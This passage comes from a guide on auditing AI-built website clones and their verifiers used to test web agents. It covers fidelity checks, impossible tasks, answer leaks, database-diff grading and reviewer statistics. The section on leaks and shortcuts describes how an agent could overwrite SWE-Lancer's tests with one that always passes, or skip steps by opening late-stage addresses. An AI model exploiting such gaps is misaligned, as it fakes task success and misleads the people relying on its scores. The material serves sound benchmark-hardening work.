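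**Personalised pages.** The real site may order cabins by the user's location, past searches or earlier bookings. *WebHarbor* lists personalised interfaces among the things its clones cannot fully capture. A reviewer can reduce the effect by using a new account or a private browser window, and should compare rules rather than individual results. The two sites can show different cabins first, but if the user sorts by price, the prices should rise in both.

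Companies sometimes show different versions of a site to different people at the same moment. ConsumerAffairs reported that three advocacy groups recruited 437 shoppers in four US cities to study the grocery delivery service Instacart. The shoppers added identical items from the same stores to their carts at the same time and stopped just before ordering. Nearly three in four items had more than one price, according to Fortune (2025). UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, published figures from the study that include eggs at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79, and crackers that cost everyone $3.99 but had three different "original" prices. Instacart announced in December 2025 that it was ending the price tests.

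A reviewer with one account would have seen one price for the eggs and could have reported a clone with another price as wrong. Reloading the page would not have revealed the other prices if Instacart kept each shopper in the same group. The study's method can reveal such differences, and it takes little effort on a small scale. Two reviewers with separate accounts perform the important steps at the same time and record both versions if they differ. The clone may match either version, as long as the audit states which one. An experiment that varied the order of the booking steps instead of prices would mislead a reviewer in the same way.

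**Later redesigns.** A clone stays the same while the original changes. *TimeWarp* illustrates how much a redesign can alter, using several versions of a wiki, a news site and a shop modelled on web design from different periods. The average number of interactive elements per page ranges from 4.4 to 34.7 across versions of the shop, about an eightfold difference, but only from 329 to 398 across versions of the wiki. One wiki version represents the whole period from 2005 to 2022. A snapshot's age is therefore a poor indicator of whether it is out of date.

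When a clone differs from today's site, the reviewer needs saved evidence from the date of the snapshot to tell why. If the old site had the same layout as the clone, the clone is accurate but old, and someone has to decide whether to update it. If the old site already looked like today's, the builder made a mistake.

**Static substitutes.** Some clones in *WebHarbor* have a static map instead of an interactive one. The reviewer can check that the map shows the right places, but can't compare dragging, zooming or selecting a marker, because the clone doesn't support these actions. A static ticker also removes a difficulty of the real site, where a price can change between the agent reading it and acting on it. The record should list the missing actions, so that nobody later adds a task that depends on them.

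### Faults that people work around

Even a careful reviewer with full access to the real application will miss some faults, because people adjust to awkward software without noticing. Pandya and colleagues found several such faults when their checking agents investigated failed runs.

Repairing EchoStay's guest-count control raised the share of affected bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. People could set the control without trouble before the repair, so a human reviewer working through the same bookings would probably have written "same" beside that step.

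Another case is EchoForum, the forum environment where agents went from completing 0 of 37 tasks to 36 after the repairs. They started at zero because the team had selected tasks they failed, but the improvement is strong evidence that the environment had caused nearly all of the failures. A reviewer may not see a slow page as a defect, because people are used to waiting for pages to load.

The EchoForge function that had no button is hard to catch either by reading the code or by using the clone. Someone who read the code would have found the function and might have assumed that it worked, while someone who used only the clone would have seen no sign that the function existed. A list of the original's controls is the best protection against this fault, but EchoForge imitates code-hosting sites in general, so it has no single original to base a list on.

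People are better able to notice other differences. For instance, an EchoStay booking ends without a confirmation screen. Anyone who has booked a room online would probably find that odd, but a verifier that reads the database would pass the booking with or without the screen.

The reviewer should therefore watch agents attempt the same tasks after finishing the human comparison. It helps to use at least two agents, one that works from screenshots and one that reads the page's text outline, since they may have trouble with different controls. When an agent gets stuck, the reviewer returns to that step in the original and compares the control there with the clone's, including its size, position, response to a click and whether it accepts typing.

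When the cause of a failure is unclear, Pandya and colleagues prefer to repair the environment, because leaving a task out of training does less harm than teaching a model the wrong lesson. This is sensible for training, but in a test, the reviewer should ask for a repair only if the control is easier to use in the original than in the clone.

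## Checking the tasks and the scoring programs

A clone can match its original at every step and still produce wrong scores, because a score also depends on the task and the verifier. The task has to be possible and clear, and the verifier has to distinguish success from failure. The reviewer needs to check both.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two properties of a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the verifier passes a run if and only if the agent did the task. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

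One of them was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for businesses such as an airline. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The verifier passes the agent on these tasks if the stored data stay the same, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The flaw was in the scoring, so even a perfect copy of an airline's booking system would not have prevented it.

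### Impossible and ambiguous tasks

Impossible tasks are best looked for among those that every agent fails. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed the 229 of 684 WebArena tasks that three different agents had all failed, and found faults in about 134. In 75 of these, the task's wording or stored answer was wrong or ambiguous, and in 59 the scoring was at fault. An agent that did everything right would have scored only about 80% on the full set. The real share of faulty tasks may be higher, because the paper did not review tasks that at least one agent had passed.

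Some tasks are impossible because of the machine they run on. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The task involved the battery percentage, but the virtual computer had no battery data. Test designers also sometimes mark a task as infeasible when it can be done. XLANG, the research group behind OSWorld, had done this with a task about changing the background of the code editor VS Code, until agents did it with an extension.

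Ambiguity is harder to notice, because the wording seems clear to anyone who already knows the answer. In the cabin task, the agent has to book "the first saved cabin". If the wishlist shows the newest item at the top, the phrase could mean the cabin at the top or the one the user saved first. The tour task is to find the two cheapest cultural tours in New York, which has no single answer if two tours tie for second cheapest.

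A reviewer can catch many of these faults by doing each task from its wording alone and writing down the result before looking at the stored answer. If the two differ, the reviewer has to find out whether the wording, the stored answer or their own work is wrong. Having a second person do the same independently helps.

Some tasks are deliberately ambiguous. *WebHarbor*'s instructions call for at least two tasks per site in which the account holds several plausible items and the agent must ask the user which one they mean. For these tasks, the reviewer should check that the verifier fails an agent that picks an item without asking, even if the guess is reasonable.

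Faults of this kind can remain for years in a benchmark that many teams use. WebArena appeared in 2023, and *Surfer 2* (2025) still found 71 tasks with wrong labels in a manual review. The errors it corrected included web addresses and locations that pointed to the wrong content.

### Leaks and shortcuts

A task can be possible and clear but far easier than it looks. Suppose an agent has to find a cabin with a hot tub for under $200 a night, with a rating of at least 4.8. If the search returns only one cabin, called "Hot Tub Hideaway, 4.9 stars, $180", the agent can answer without comparing cabins. Coding agents easily produce pages like this because they often build them when they already know the task.

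The hardening stage of the *WebHarbor* pipeline has four rules against such faults, and a reviewer can check the results in the browser.

| Rule | Fault that it prevents | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| No answers in the result list | The agent reads the answer without opening an item | Searches in the task's own words and looks for the answer in titles, snippets, counts and sort order |
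| At least five near misses per task | Almost any result is correct | Counts the items that fail exactly one condition |
| Full matches make up at most half of the results | A careless choice is often right | Counts the items that meet every condition |
| Consistent fields | Two different answers are defensible | Compares the result card, the item's page and the account records |

The rules also limit each task to between one and three full matches. With five near misses, an agent that picks a result at random is right one time in six if there is one match, and three times in eight (37.5%) if there are three. The 50% limit therefore matters only when some near misses don't appear in the search results, which is a reason to count the results on the page rather than the records in the database.

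The mix of near misses matters as well as the number. If all five cabins fail on price, an agent that ignores the hot tub and the rating can still choose correctly. The reviewer should check that each condition rules out at least one near miss.

*WebHarbor* keeps each item's data consistent by treating its structured specifications as the correct version. If a coding agent removes the hot tub from a cabin's specifications, it must also update the description, the tags and the result card. Otherwise, two agents being tested could give different but justified answers because one read the card and the other read the specifications.

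Hardening can also make a clone less faithful. Many real sites show prices and ratings in their result lists and let users sort by them. Removing these details from a clone would prevent a leak but make the search harder than on the original. *WebHarbor* allows for one such case by permitting details such as a size in an item's name if the real site uses them to identify the product. More generally, if the original shows the information, the clone should show it too, and the developers should change the task to require something further.

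Other shortcuts let an agent skip part of the task. The agents in the *WebHarbor* experiments can open any address directly, so a reviewer should copy the address of a page late in the process, such as the payment form, and open it in a fresh session. If the clone lets the visitor continue without choosing dates and the original does not, the clone has this kind of shortcut.

An agent may also be able to access the scoring program. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In *WebHarbor*, the system's administrator account owns the initial copy of the database and the site's access log, which keeps them out of the agent's control.

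A task with an open shortcut is unsound even if current agents don't use the shortcut. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes agents that did the real work on such tasks, but a later agent could pass them without the ability being tested. The paper therefore recommends a new audit whenever the task, the verifier or the scoring rule changes.

### Comparing stored data before and after a run

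*WebHarbor* grades tasks that change data by comparing two copies of the database, as do Pandya and colleagues. Each system saves a copy of the seed state, lets the agent work, and then lists every row the run added, changed or deleted. The verifier compares this list with the change the task required.

Checking only the final database would be less reliable than comparing it with the seed state. If the seed state already held a booking for the right cabin, a verifier that searched for such a booking would pass an agent that did nothing. The comparison excludes that booking because it appears in both copies.

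The two projects differ in how they treat additional changes, such as the duplicate booking described earlier. *WebHarbor*'s verifiers reject changes to unrelated tables, rows or fields, and they require the data to stay unchanged when the task is only to answer a question. Pandya and colleagues give the list of changes to a language model, which checks for the required change and accepts extra ones, such as starring an email that the agent only had to mark as read.

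Suppose an agent books the right cabin for two guests on the right dates, but along the way it saves a third cabin to the wishlist by pressing a heart icon. The comparison shows two changes.

| Table | Change during the run | Did the task ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings | One new row with the right cabin, dates and number of guests | Yes |
| Wishlist items | One new row with a third cabin | No |

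Both verifiers read the data correctly, but the run passes under Pandya and colleagues' rule and fails under *WebHarbor*'s. The first rule measures whether the agent can make the booking, and the second, stricter rule measures whether it can do so without changing anything else.

The two rules can produce very different scores. If an agent makes the requested change in 80% of runs but also makes an unwanted change in a quarter of those runs, it scores 80% under the tolerant rule and 60% under the strict one. The higher score is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the agent can operate a booking form. Someone deciding whether to let the agent into their own account should care more about the lower score, because the tolerant rule would also pass an agent that made the booking and cancelled another trip.

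Strict grading can fail correct runs, because applications store many things that the user did not ask for. If the clone adds a row to a "recently viewed" table each time someone opens a cabin, every correct run will contain unrequested changes, so the verifier has to ignore that table. A reviewer can find such cases by doing the task carefully by hand and reading the complete list of changes.

Developers can score success and side effects separately instead of choosing a single rule. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled agents' runs for each as a separate question. A clone's verifier could likewise give one verdict on the requested change and another on everything else. The reviewer would then only need to decide which extra changes count as harmful.

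### Testing the verifier

A reviewer can test a verifier without reading its code, by submitting runs whose correct verdict is already known. These trials would suit the cabin task:

| Trial | Correct verdict | Fault that a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing and give an empty answer | Fail | The verifier accepts unchanged data |
| Do the task as intended | Pass | The stored answer is out of date |
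| Open the cabin through the search page, not the wishlist, once its name is known | Pass | The verifier requires one particular route |
| Report the total as "412 dollars" where the stored answer is "$412.00" | Pass | The verifier compares text too literally |
| Book the right cabin for three guests | Fail | The verifier ignores the number of guests |
| Claim that the booking is done without making it | Fail | The verifier trusts the agent's answer |
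| Make the booking but report every price on the site | Fail | The verifier only looks for the right number somewhere in the answer |

Faults like these occur in established benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's text matching ignored irrelevant additions, so an agent could include extra answers and still pass. Its AI judge also accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". They estimate that such problems inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

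Pandya and colleagues' rules for questions are open to similar abuse. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right information, even if it also contains other material. This is fair to an agent that mentions the date as well as the time, but a reviewer should check whether an agent that lists all the candidates without choosing one is also marked correct.

Rejecting correct work is often the harder fault to avoid, because designers have to anticipate every acceptable result. XLANG gives the example of a task that asks an agent to join two spreadsheet files but does not specify what to do with the header rows. The agent might keep both headers or only one, so the verifier has to accept every valid way of joining the files unless the designers rewrite the task so that only one result is correct.

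Some *WebHarbor* verifiers also check which pages the agent visited. This helps catch an agent that guessed a cabin's rating instead of looking it up. But if the search page also shows the rating, an agent can read it there and still fail a verifier that requires a visit to the cabin's own page. *WebHarbor* acknowledges that its verifiers and AI judges may overlook valid alternative solutions.

### How verifier errors change a score

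*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* directly estimates verifier accuracy in AI-built clones. Graduate students rated 30 instances and judged that the verifier correctly determined success in 76% of them. With so few instances, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 91%.

The researchers attribute most of the errors to resets. Some clones fill their database with randomly generated records, and a reset did not always reuse the random seed, the number that makes the generator produce the same records again. One of their tasks is to find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio, and the stored answer includes the name "Reed-Hill Apartments". If a reset generates different listings, the stored answer is no longer correct. The researchers say that rerunning the program that produced the answer fixes this. Restoring an exact copy of the database,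 as *WebHarbor* does, prevents the problem.

The paper defends the 76% figure partly by arguing that the verifiers follow fixed rules and give the same verdict every time. That makes their errors easier to trace, but a verifier with a wrong stored answer will repeat the same wrong verdict.

The effect on a comparison between agents is easy to calculate. Let p be an agent's true success rate and e the probability of a wrong verdict, and suppose that errors are symmetric, meaning equally likely for successful and failed runs. The measured rate is then

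p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With e = 0.24, the factor 1 − 2e is 0.52. An agent that truly succeeds in 60% of runs scores 55.2%, and one that succeeds in 50% scores 50.0%. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5.2. The developers would need almost four times as many tasks to distinguish the two agents with the same confidence.

The verifier's errors may not be symmetric. An outdated stored answer, for example, causes correct runs to fail far more often than it causes wrong ones to pass. If the verifier rejected 24% of correct runs and made no other errors, the two agents would score 45.6% and 38.0%, a gap of 7.6 points, and both scores would be far too low.

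Errors can also reverse a ranking if they affect one agent more than another. Suppose one agent completes 60% of its runs correctly and another completes 50%, but the first writes its answers in full sentences. If a literal text comparison rejects 30% of the first agent's correct runs and 10% of the second's, the first agent will score 42% and the second 45%.

Verifiers can stop working after release. In EchoChat, Pandya and colleagues' team-messaging environment, the verifier no longer matched the data, and only 34% of the tasks could be graded. Realigning the two raised that to 99%. If the developers had counted the ungradable tasks as failures, a perfect agent would have scored 34%, and nothing in the chat application would have looked wrong. Any repair that changes the seed data, including hardening tasks, can cause this mismatch, so the reviewer should repeat the verifier trials after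 the last change to the data.

### What people found in established benchmarks

These problems are also common outside AI-built clones. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models labelled all the runs, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The failure score was wrong for 15.3% of the runs, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 22%. The verifier had rejected a successful run in 10.7% of all runs, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%.

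| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena (self-hosted websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The broken AssistantBench tasks involved problems such as CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked, which a clone avoids. Rejected valid solutions are a greater concern for an auditor of clones. WorkArena's verifiers check stored records and had no detected errors, which supports grading by stored data, but with only 24 runs, their true error rate could be as high as one in eight. OSWorld's verifiers also check the state of the machine, yet they rejected eight valid solutions. A verifier with access to the data can still reject a valid solution if the person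 who wrote it overlooked an acceptable outcome.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* how such errors can distort an experiment. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks with a memory aid that recorded its progress, and in some runs they also gave it a guide to the usual procedure. People then reviewed the failed runs.

| Support for the agent | Step limit | Passed by the verifier | Successful after human review |
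|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | 15 | 49 | 58 |
| Memory aid | 25 | 43 | 57 |
| Memory aid and guide | 15 | 49 | 61 |
| Memory aid and guide | 25 | 51 | 63 |

The review added between 9 and 14 successes per row, or 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In the verifier's scores, the agent with only the memory aid completed six fewer tasks when the limit was raised from 15 to 25 steps, but after the review the difference was one task. The guide had appeared to make no difference at 15 steps, but after the review the agent with the guide was ahead by three tasks. The corrected gain from the guide was not statistically significant at either limit, so the results are better evidence about the verifier than about the guide.

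Gan and colleagues' correction rules would also suit an audit of a clone. Reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the evidence showed that the run met the task's requirements and they could identify the verifier's fault. They gave most weight to the environment's state and task records, then to screenshots, the results of individual actions and the final answer. The agent's notes came last and could not override what the reviewers observed. The team published the original scores beside the corrected ones, so readers can see how much the review changed them.

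Both of these audits examined only failures, so they could only raise scores. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs from five benchmarks, including runs that the verifiers had passed. When a rule-based verifier passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the verifiers passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. These figures imply that the verifiers passed about two-thirds as many runs as the experts did. They wrongly rejected runs more often than they wrongly passed them. A reviewer who wants a fair estimate for a clone therefore needs to sample passes as well as failures.

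Human labels are also imperfect. When a second annotator labelled one agent's WebArena runs, the two annotators agreed in 89.3% of cases on whether the agent had succeeded. The team settled disagreements through discussion, and an audit of a clone should leave time for this.

An audit can improve the test itself as well as correct its scores. *WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty checks. The new verifiers compare numbers and dates by value instead of searching for text, and they confirm changes in the stored data. Agents must also answer in a fixed format with an explicit status, so an empty reply no longer counts as "not possible". On the one agent tested, these changes reduced wrongful failures by about 11%. The accompanying software, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, can also rescore saved runs without restarting the websites.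 Developers of clones should save enough evidence to do the same, because otherwise they must rerun all the agents every time they repair a verifier.

### Agreement between WebHarbor's verifiers and its AI judge

*WebHarbor* checks its verifiers with a second grader, an AI agent that judges each finished run. A reviewer writes the verifier and a plain-language description of success. The judge receives that description, the tested agent's actions, the screenshots and the final answer, and it can inspect the database and the site's code. It can also report that the task was impossible, but its verdict does not change the official score.

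On the 306 test tasks, the verifier and an AI judge agreed in 87.0% to 99.6% of runs, depending on the agent. This is weak independent evidence that the test set is reliable, although the team presents it as support. The team first ran the candidate tasks with five models and kept only those on which the two graders agreed in most runs, so the high agreement on the remaining tasks is largely a result of that selection. The judge can also see the verifier's code and verdict, and the same reviewer wrote the criteria for both, so a reviewer's misunderstanding of the task would probably affect both graders.

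The results for GPT-6-Astra, the strongest agent in the experiment, show how much the graders can still differ. The agent worked either through a browser alone or through OpenCode, a coding tool with added browser controls.

| How GPT-6-Astra worked | Passed by the verifier | Passed by the AI judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser alone | 86.7% | 95.4% | 90.3% |
| OpenCode | 83.0% | 95.7% | 88.1% |

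According to the paper's text, the model exceeds 95% under both measures, but in the paper's table it does so only under the judge. With the browser alone, the verifier marked about 13% of runs as failures and the judge marked under 5%. The judge therefore counted roughly two-thirds of the verifier's failures as successes.

Both graders pass nearly everything here, so much of the 90% agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.42. For GPT-5.5 in the same browser set-up, both graders gave a pass rate of about 27%, and kappa was about 0.96. After correcting for chance, the graders therefore agree least on the agent that makes the fewest mistakes.

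The choice of grader also affects how large an improvement appears. The small model the team trained in *WebHarbor* beat its starting version by 0.9 points according to the verifier (30.0% against 29.1%) and by 6.0 points according to the judge (41.5% against 35.5%). Another language model judged success to set the training reward, so the training may have favoured runs that AI judges accept.

These figures can't establish which grader is right. The verifier may be rejecting valid solutions, or the judge may be overlooking wrong details and unwanted changes. A person could settle much of this by reading the disputed runs. There are about 30 of them for GPT-6-Astra with the browser alone. The reviewer should judge each run from the database and screenshots before seeing either grader's verdict. They should also read some runs on which the graders agreed, because a fault that misleads both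 graders won't show up in the disputed runs.

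## Dividing the work between automated rounds and human rounds

A person needs hours per site to compare a clone with its original, perform every task and test every verifier, and a clone usually goes through several versions before anyone tests an agent in it. Developers therefore have to decide which checks to repeat on every version, when a person should look, and how to tell when they have checked enough.

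### A working order

The cheapest checks should run first and most often. A sensible order has four steps:

1. On every build (each new version of the clone's code or data), a program runs the smoke test, the browser tests, the golden-path tests and the reset test.
2. Once a build passes, agents attempt the tasks, and the developers repair any fault in the clone that these trials reveal.
3. A person then compares the clone with the original.
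4. For each defect the person finds, a coding agent repairs the clone and writes an automated test, which joins the checks in step 1.

The first step takes little time. In *WebHarbor*, a reset takes about seven seconds on average and a verifier about four. An average site has 23 tasks, so resetting the site and running the verifier for each one takes about four minutes, plus the time the test scripts need to carry out the tasks.

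The second step doesn't require agents to succeed at every task. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes a system that generates tasks together with environments for them. The system repairs an environment when validation finds a fault, such as a missing resource, but not merely because an agent failed. The same rule suits a clone, so the trials are finished when the clone causes none of the remaining failures. A developer who waited for every task to succeed would be tempted to make the clone easier than the original.

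The human comparison comes third so that the reviewer doesn't spend time on obvious faults. The developers should save recordings of the agent trials for the reviewer to watch after the comparison, because seeing the agents' routes first may influence where the reviewer looks.

The tests in step 4 are regression tests, which check that an old defect has not returned. To check for the defect that left the host's inbox empty, a script would sign in as a guest, send a question with newly generated text, sign in as the host and look for that text at the top of the inbox. The developers should first confirm that the script fails on the faulty build, because a script that passes there does not detect the defect.

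Most of the builder's own tests take their expected results from the builder's plan, but a regression test written after a side-by-side comparison takes them from the real software. Each human round therefore adds some knowledge of that software to the automated checks. Some findings, such as a photograph of the wrong cabin, are hard to check with a script. They can go into the coding agents' instructions instead, as *WebHarbor* does with known answer leaks.

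### Bringing people in before the build

The drawback of this order is that people find omissions late. Suppose the coding agent overlooked the guest-count step. By the time a reviewer notices, the step is missing from the booking form, the database, the seed bookings, the tasks, the verifiers and the golden-path scripts, and the agent has to change all of them. Someone who had spent twenty minutes with the original could have prevented this by adding a line to the specification.

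Several pipelines do involve people at this point. For most of its sites, *WebHarbor* has contributors name the main functional areas, which a language model expands into candidate tasks. People then revise the tasks for coverage, feasibility and depth. Pandya and colleagues begin with scenarios that people write by hand.

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) generates environments in which agents call imitation online services, such as email. If a task needs a service missing from the library, the system designs, builds and tests one, then asks the user to confirm it before adding it. That single confirmation covers every later task that uses the service.

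Noronha and colleagues also start with a specification, but a language model writes it. Their "blueprint" sets out the valid solutions, what the environment must contain and how to verify the result. Before building anything, the system checks that an agent could find all the information it needs with the tools provided. This check is a good way to avoid impossible tasks, but the blueprint, like other machine-written plans, gives less protection against a misunderstanding of the real product.

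A reviewer can do half of the side-by-side comparison before the clone exists by performing the steps in the original software and noting what happens. As with recordings, the team should withhold some of these notes from the coding agent and use the withheld notes only for the later comparison.

Early review cannot replace the later comparison. Many of the defects in *WebHarbor*'s pilot study, such as unresponsive buttons, probably arose while agents were writing the code, and a better specification would not have prevented them. If a reviewer has only a few hours for a site, it seems reasonable to spend the first on the original and the rest on the finished clone.

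### How four pipelines use people

Four projects from earlier sections divide the work differently. In the table, VeriEnv is the system from *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*.

| Project | People's part before the build | What people inspect afterwards | Human time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebHarbor* | Choose sites and revise tasks | Every site and every task | Two or three rounds of one to two hours per site |
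| Liu and colleagues | Describe everyday tasks in a user study | Failed agent runs, a random sample, and everything in the final release | None |
| VeriEnv | Choose sites from existing lists | A sample of 30 instances | None |
| Pandya and colleagues | Write the first scenarios | The agents' work, as supervisors | None |

*WebHarbor* uses people most heavily. It had 29 reviewers and at least 33 contributors, and some people did both jobs. All were volunteers, and the paper lists them as authors. An average of 3.3 people worked on each site.

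Even so, a reviewer who spent an entire round on the 23 tasks of an average site would have only 2.6 to 5.2 minutes per task. That is enough to confirm that a simple task works, but it is tight for the cabin task, which requires a comparison, a booking and a report. It probably also leaves no time to repeat each task on the original. Later rounds should be less hurried, because reviewers retest only the flows that a repair affected.

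Liu and colleagues have their experts spend most of their time on failed runs. A validation agent attempts every task in a new app, and the verifier decides whether it succeeded. The pipeline provisionally accepts the tasks that pass. Experts examine each failed run and decide whether the agent or the environment was at fault. If it was the environment, they write feedback, the coding agent makes repairs, and the app goes through validation again.

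People then inspect a random sample for usability, consistent logic and sensible tasks, though the paper does not give the sample's size. They manually verified all 63 apps and 120 tasks in the final release. The pipeline has produced more than 1,000 tasks, so most have not had this full check and may be less reliable than those in the release.

VeriEnv's human evaluation measured the quality of the tasks but was not used to repair them. The students judged that 90% of the tasks they rated could be carried out as described. If those tasks were typical of all 7,400, about 740 would be impossible, but the evaluation could identify only the few in the sample. Such a sample helps readers judge how good a collection is, but it does little to improve the collection unless the developers trace each fault to its cause and look for the same cause elsewhere.

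Pandya and colleagues have agents do most of the work of building the environments, checking them, grouping faults and repairing them. They describe human supervision and quality assurance as an additional layer over the whole process. They don't say what the supervisors examined or how long it took, so a reader can't tell how many of the defects people caught.

The choice of reviewer matters as well as the timing. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that agents display, had psychologists audit 450 automatically built candidate environments. The psychologists judged whether each environment kept the theme of its source task, was realistic and had no contradictions. A clone of hospital or banking software similarly needs a reviewer who uses such software at work, because a workflow that lacks an approval step may look sensible to everyone else.

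### What a review of failures misses

Sending failed runs to people uses their time efficiently, since a failure may mean something is wrong. But a pipeline that examines only failures will not send reviewers the runs that succeed because the clone is too easy or the verifier accepts wrong work.

In Liu and colleagues' imitation of the video service iQIYI, for example, one task is to buy a particular art book and have it sent to a new address under the name "TestUser". The published verifier finds an order with the book's title and checks that its address contains that name, so an agent that also bought three other products would pass. The developers may be willing to tolerate extra purchases, but reviewers who looked only at failed runs would not learn that the verifier allows them.

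The automated part of Pandya and colleagues' pipeline has a similar gap, because the checking agents re-examine only failed runs. Successful runs become training examples, so the model would train on any run that the verifier wrongly passed.

This gap widens as agents improve. Experts look at 60 runs if the validation agent fails 60 of 100 tasks, but only five if it fails five. A shortcut in the clone also raises the success rate, so experts examine fewer runs. Yet wrong passes are common enough to matter. In the study by Lù and colleagues, experts disagreed with about 16% of the passes that rule-based verifiers gave.

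The remedy is to review some passes as well as the failures. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, and eight of those passes are wrong. Reviewing only the 30 failures would miss all eight. A reviewer who also examined 20 randomly chosen passes would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one wrong pass, and would find about 2.3 on average.

Some successes deserve attention whether or not they fall into the random sample:

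- runs that took fewer steps than a person needs in the original
- tasks that even a weak agent passes every time
- runs on which a second grader disagreed with the verifier.

The reviewer should calculate the error rate from the random sample alone, because including runs chosen because they looked suspicious would inflate it.

*WebHarbor* largely avoids the selection problem because its reviewers perform every task, whether or not an agent has succeeded at it. However, completing a task correctly does not show that the verifier would reject incorrect work, so reviewers also need the verifier trials.

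### What the work costs

*WebHarbor*'s figures imply two to six hours of review per site, based on two or three rounds of one to two hours each. For all 153 sites, the total is 306 to 918 hours. Divided equally among the 29 reviewers, that would be about 11 to 32 hours each over the five-month project.

VeriEnv takes an average of 83.5 minutes of machine time and $3.60 per site, including debugging and writing the tasks. For 149 sites, that is about 207 machine hours and $536.

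At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, *WebHarbor*'s reviewing would cost $80 to $240 per site, or roughly 20 to 70 times as much as VeriEnv's machine work. These figures cover different parts of the process, so they don't show how much more one method costs than the other. *WebHarbor*'s figure covers only reviewing and leaves out its coding agents and the contributors who guided them, while VeriEnv's covers construction and leaves out the students' evaluation.

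The finished sites also differ. *WebHarbor*'s reviewers had defects repaired before approving a site, while VeriEnv's sites still had some broken searches and unreliable verifiers. Bringing VeriEnv's sites up to *WebHarbor*'s standard would take many more hours of human work, but nobody has measured how many.

Li and colleagues generated 1,040 environments for $80, or about eight cents each, and found them at least as coherent and clear as human-written ones. This low cost also calls for caution, because an environment can be coherent and clear without resembling a real service.

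For planning, the most useful measure would be how many serious defects reviewers find per hour. *WebHarbor* gives the number and length of its rounds but not what each round found, so readers can't tell whether the third round was worthwhile. A team can easily collect this information by recording the round, time spent and severity beside each defect. If the second round on most sites finds only minor defects, the team can move hours from second rounds to first rounds on other sites.

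### Deciding when to stop

*WebHarbor*'s reviewers continue until they approve the site, and Pandya and colleagues' agents continue until 95% of their checks pass and no blocker is open. Neither rule estimates how many defects remain undiscovered. Two simple statistical methods can do this, but both depend on assumptions that an audit may not meet.

**No defects in a random sample.** Suppose a reviewer picks 60 tasks at random from a large collection, checks each one against the original and finds no serious defects. Some of the other tasks may still be defective. If a share p of all tasks is defective, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

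p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 60 tasks, the limit is about 5%. It falls to 3% after checking 100 tasks without finding a defect, and to 1% after 300. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had the side effect being studied. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that an exact formula also allows other confidence levels. At 90% confidence, the limit is about 2.3/n.

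The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every defect in the tasks they check. If they notice only 70% of the defective tasks, the limit for 60 clean checks rises from 5% to about 7%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about medicine, advising readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

The checks must also be random and independent. Tasks on one site share its search, sign-in and database, so 60 tasks from three sites provide much less information than 60 from 60 sites. The rule therefore suits a collection such as VeriEnv's, with 7,400 tasks, better than a single clone with 23, where a reviewer can check every task.

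Teams can also misuse the rule by drawing new samples until one is clean. If 5% of the tasks are defective, a sample of 60 will contain no defects about 4.6% of the time. A team that repairs only the tasks that fail before drawing each new sample has about a 21% chance of getting at least one clean sample in five attempts, even though the collection has hardly improved. The audit record should therefore include failed attempts.

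**The overlap between two reviewers.** The other method is capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In an audit, each reviewer's list of defects is a catch. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), which applies the method to astronomy, gives the basic formula:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

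Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defects that the two reviewers found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 defects in a clone and the second finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found half of the defects that the first did. If that reviewer also found half of all the defects, the total is 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different defects (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain undiscovered.

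With such small numbers, a corrected formula is preferable:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

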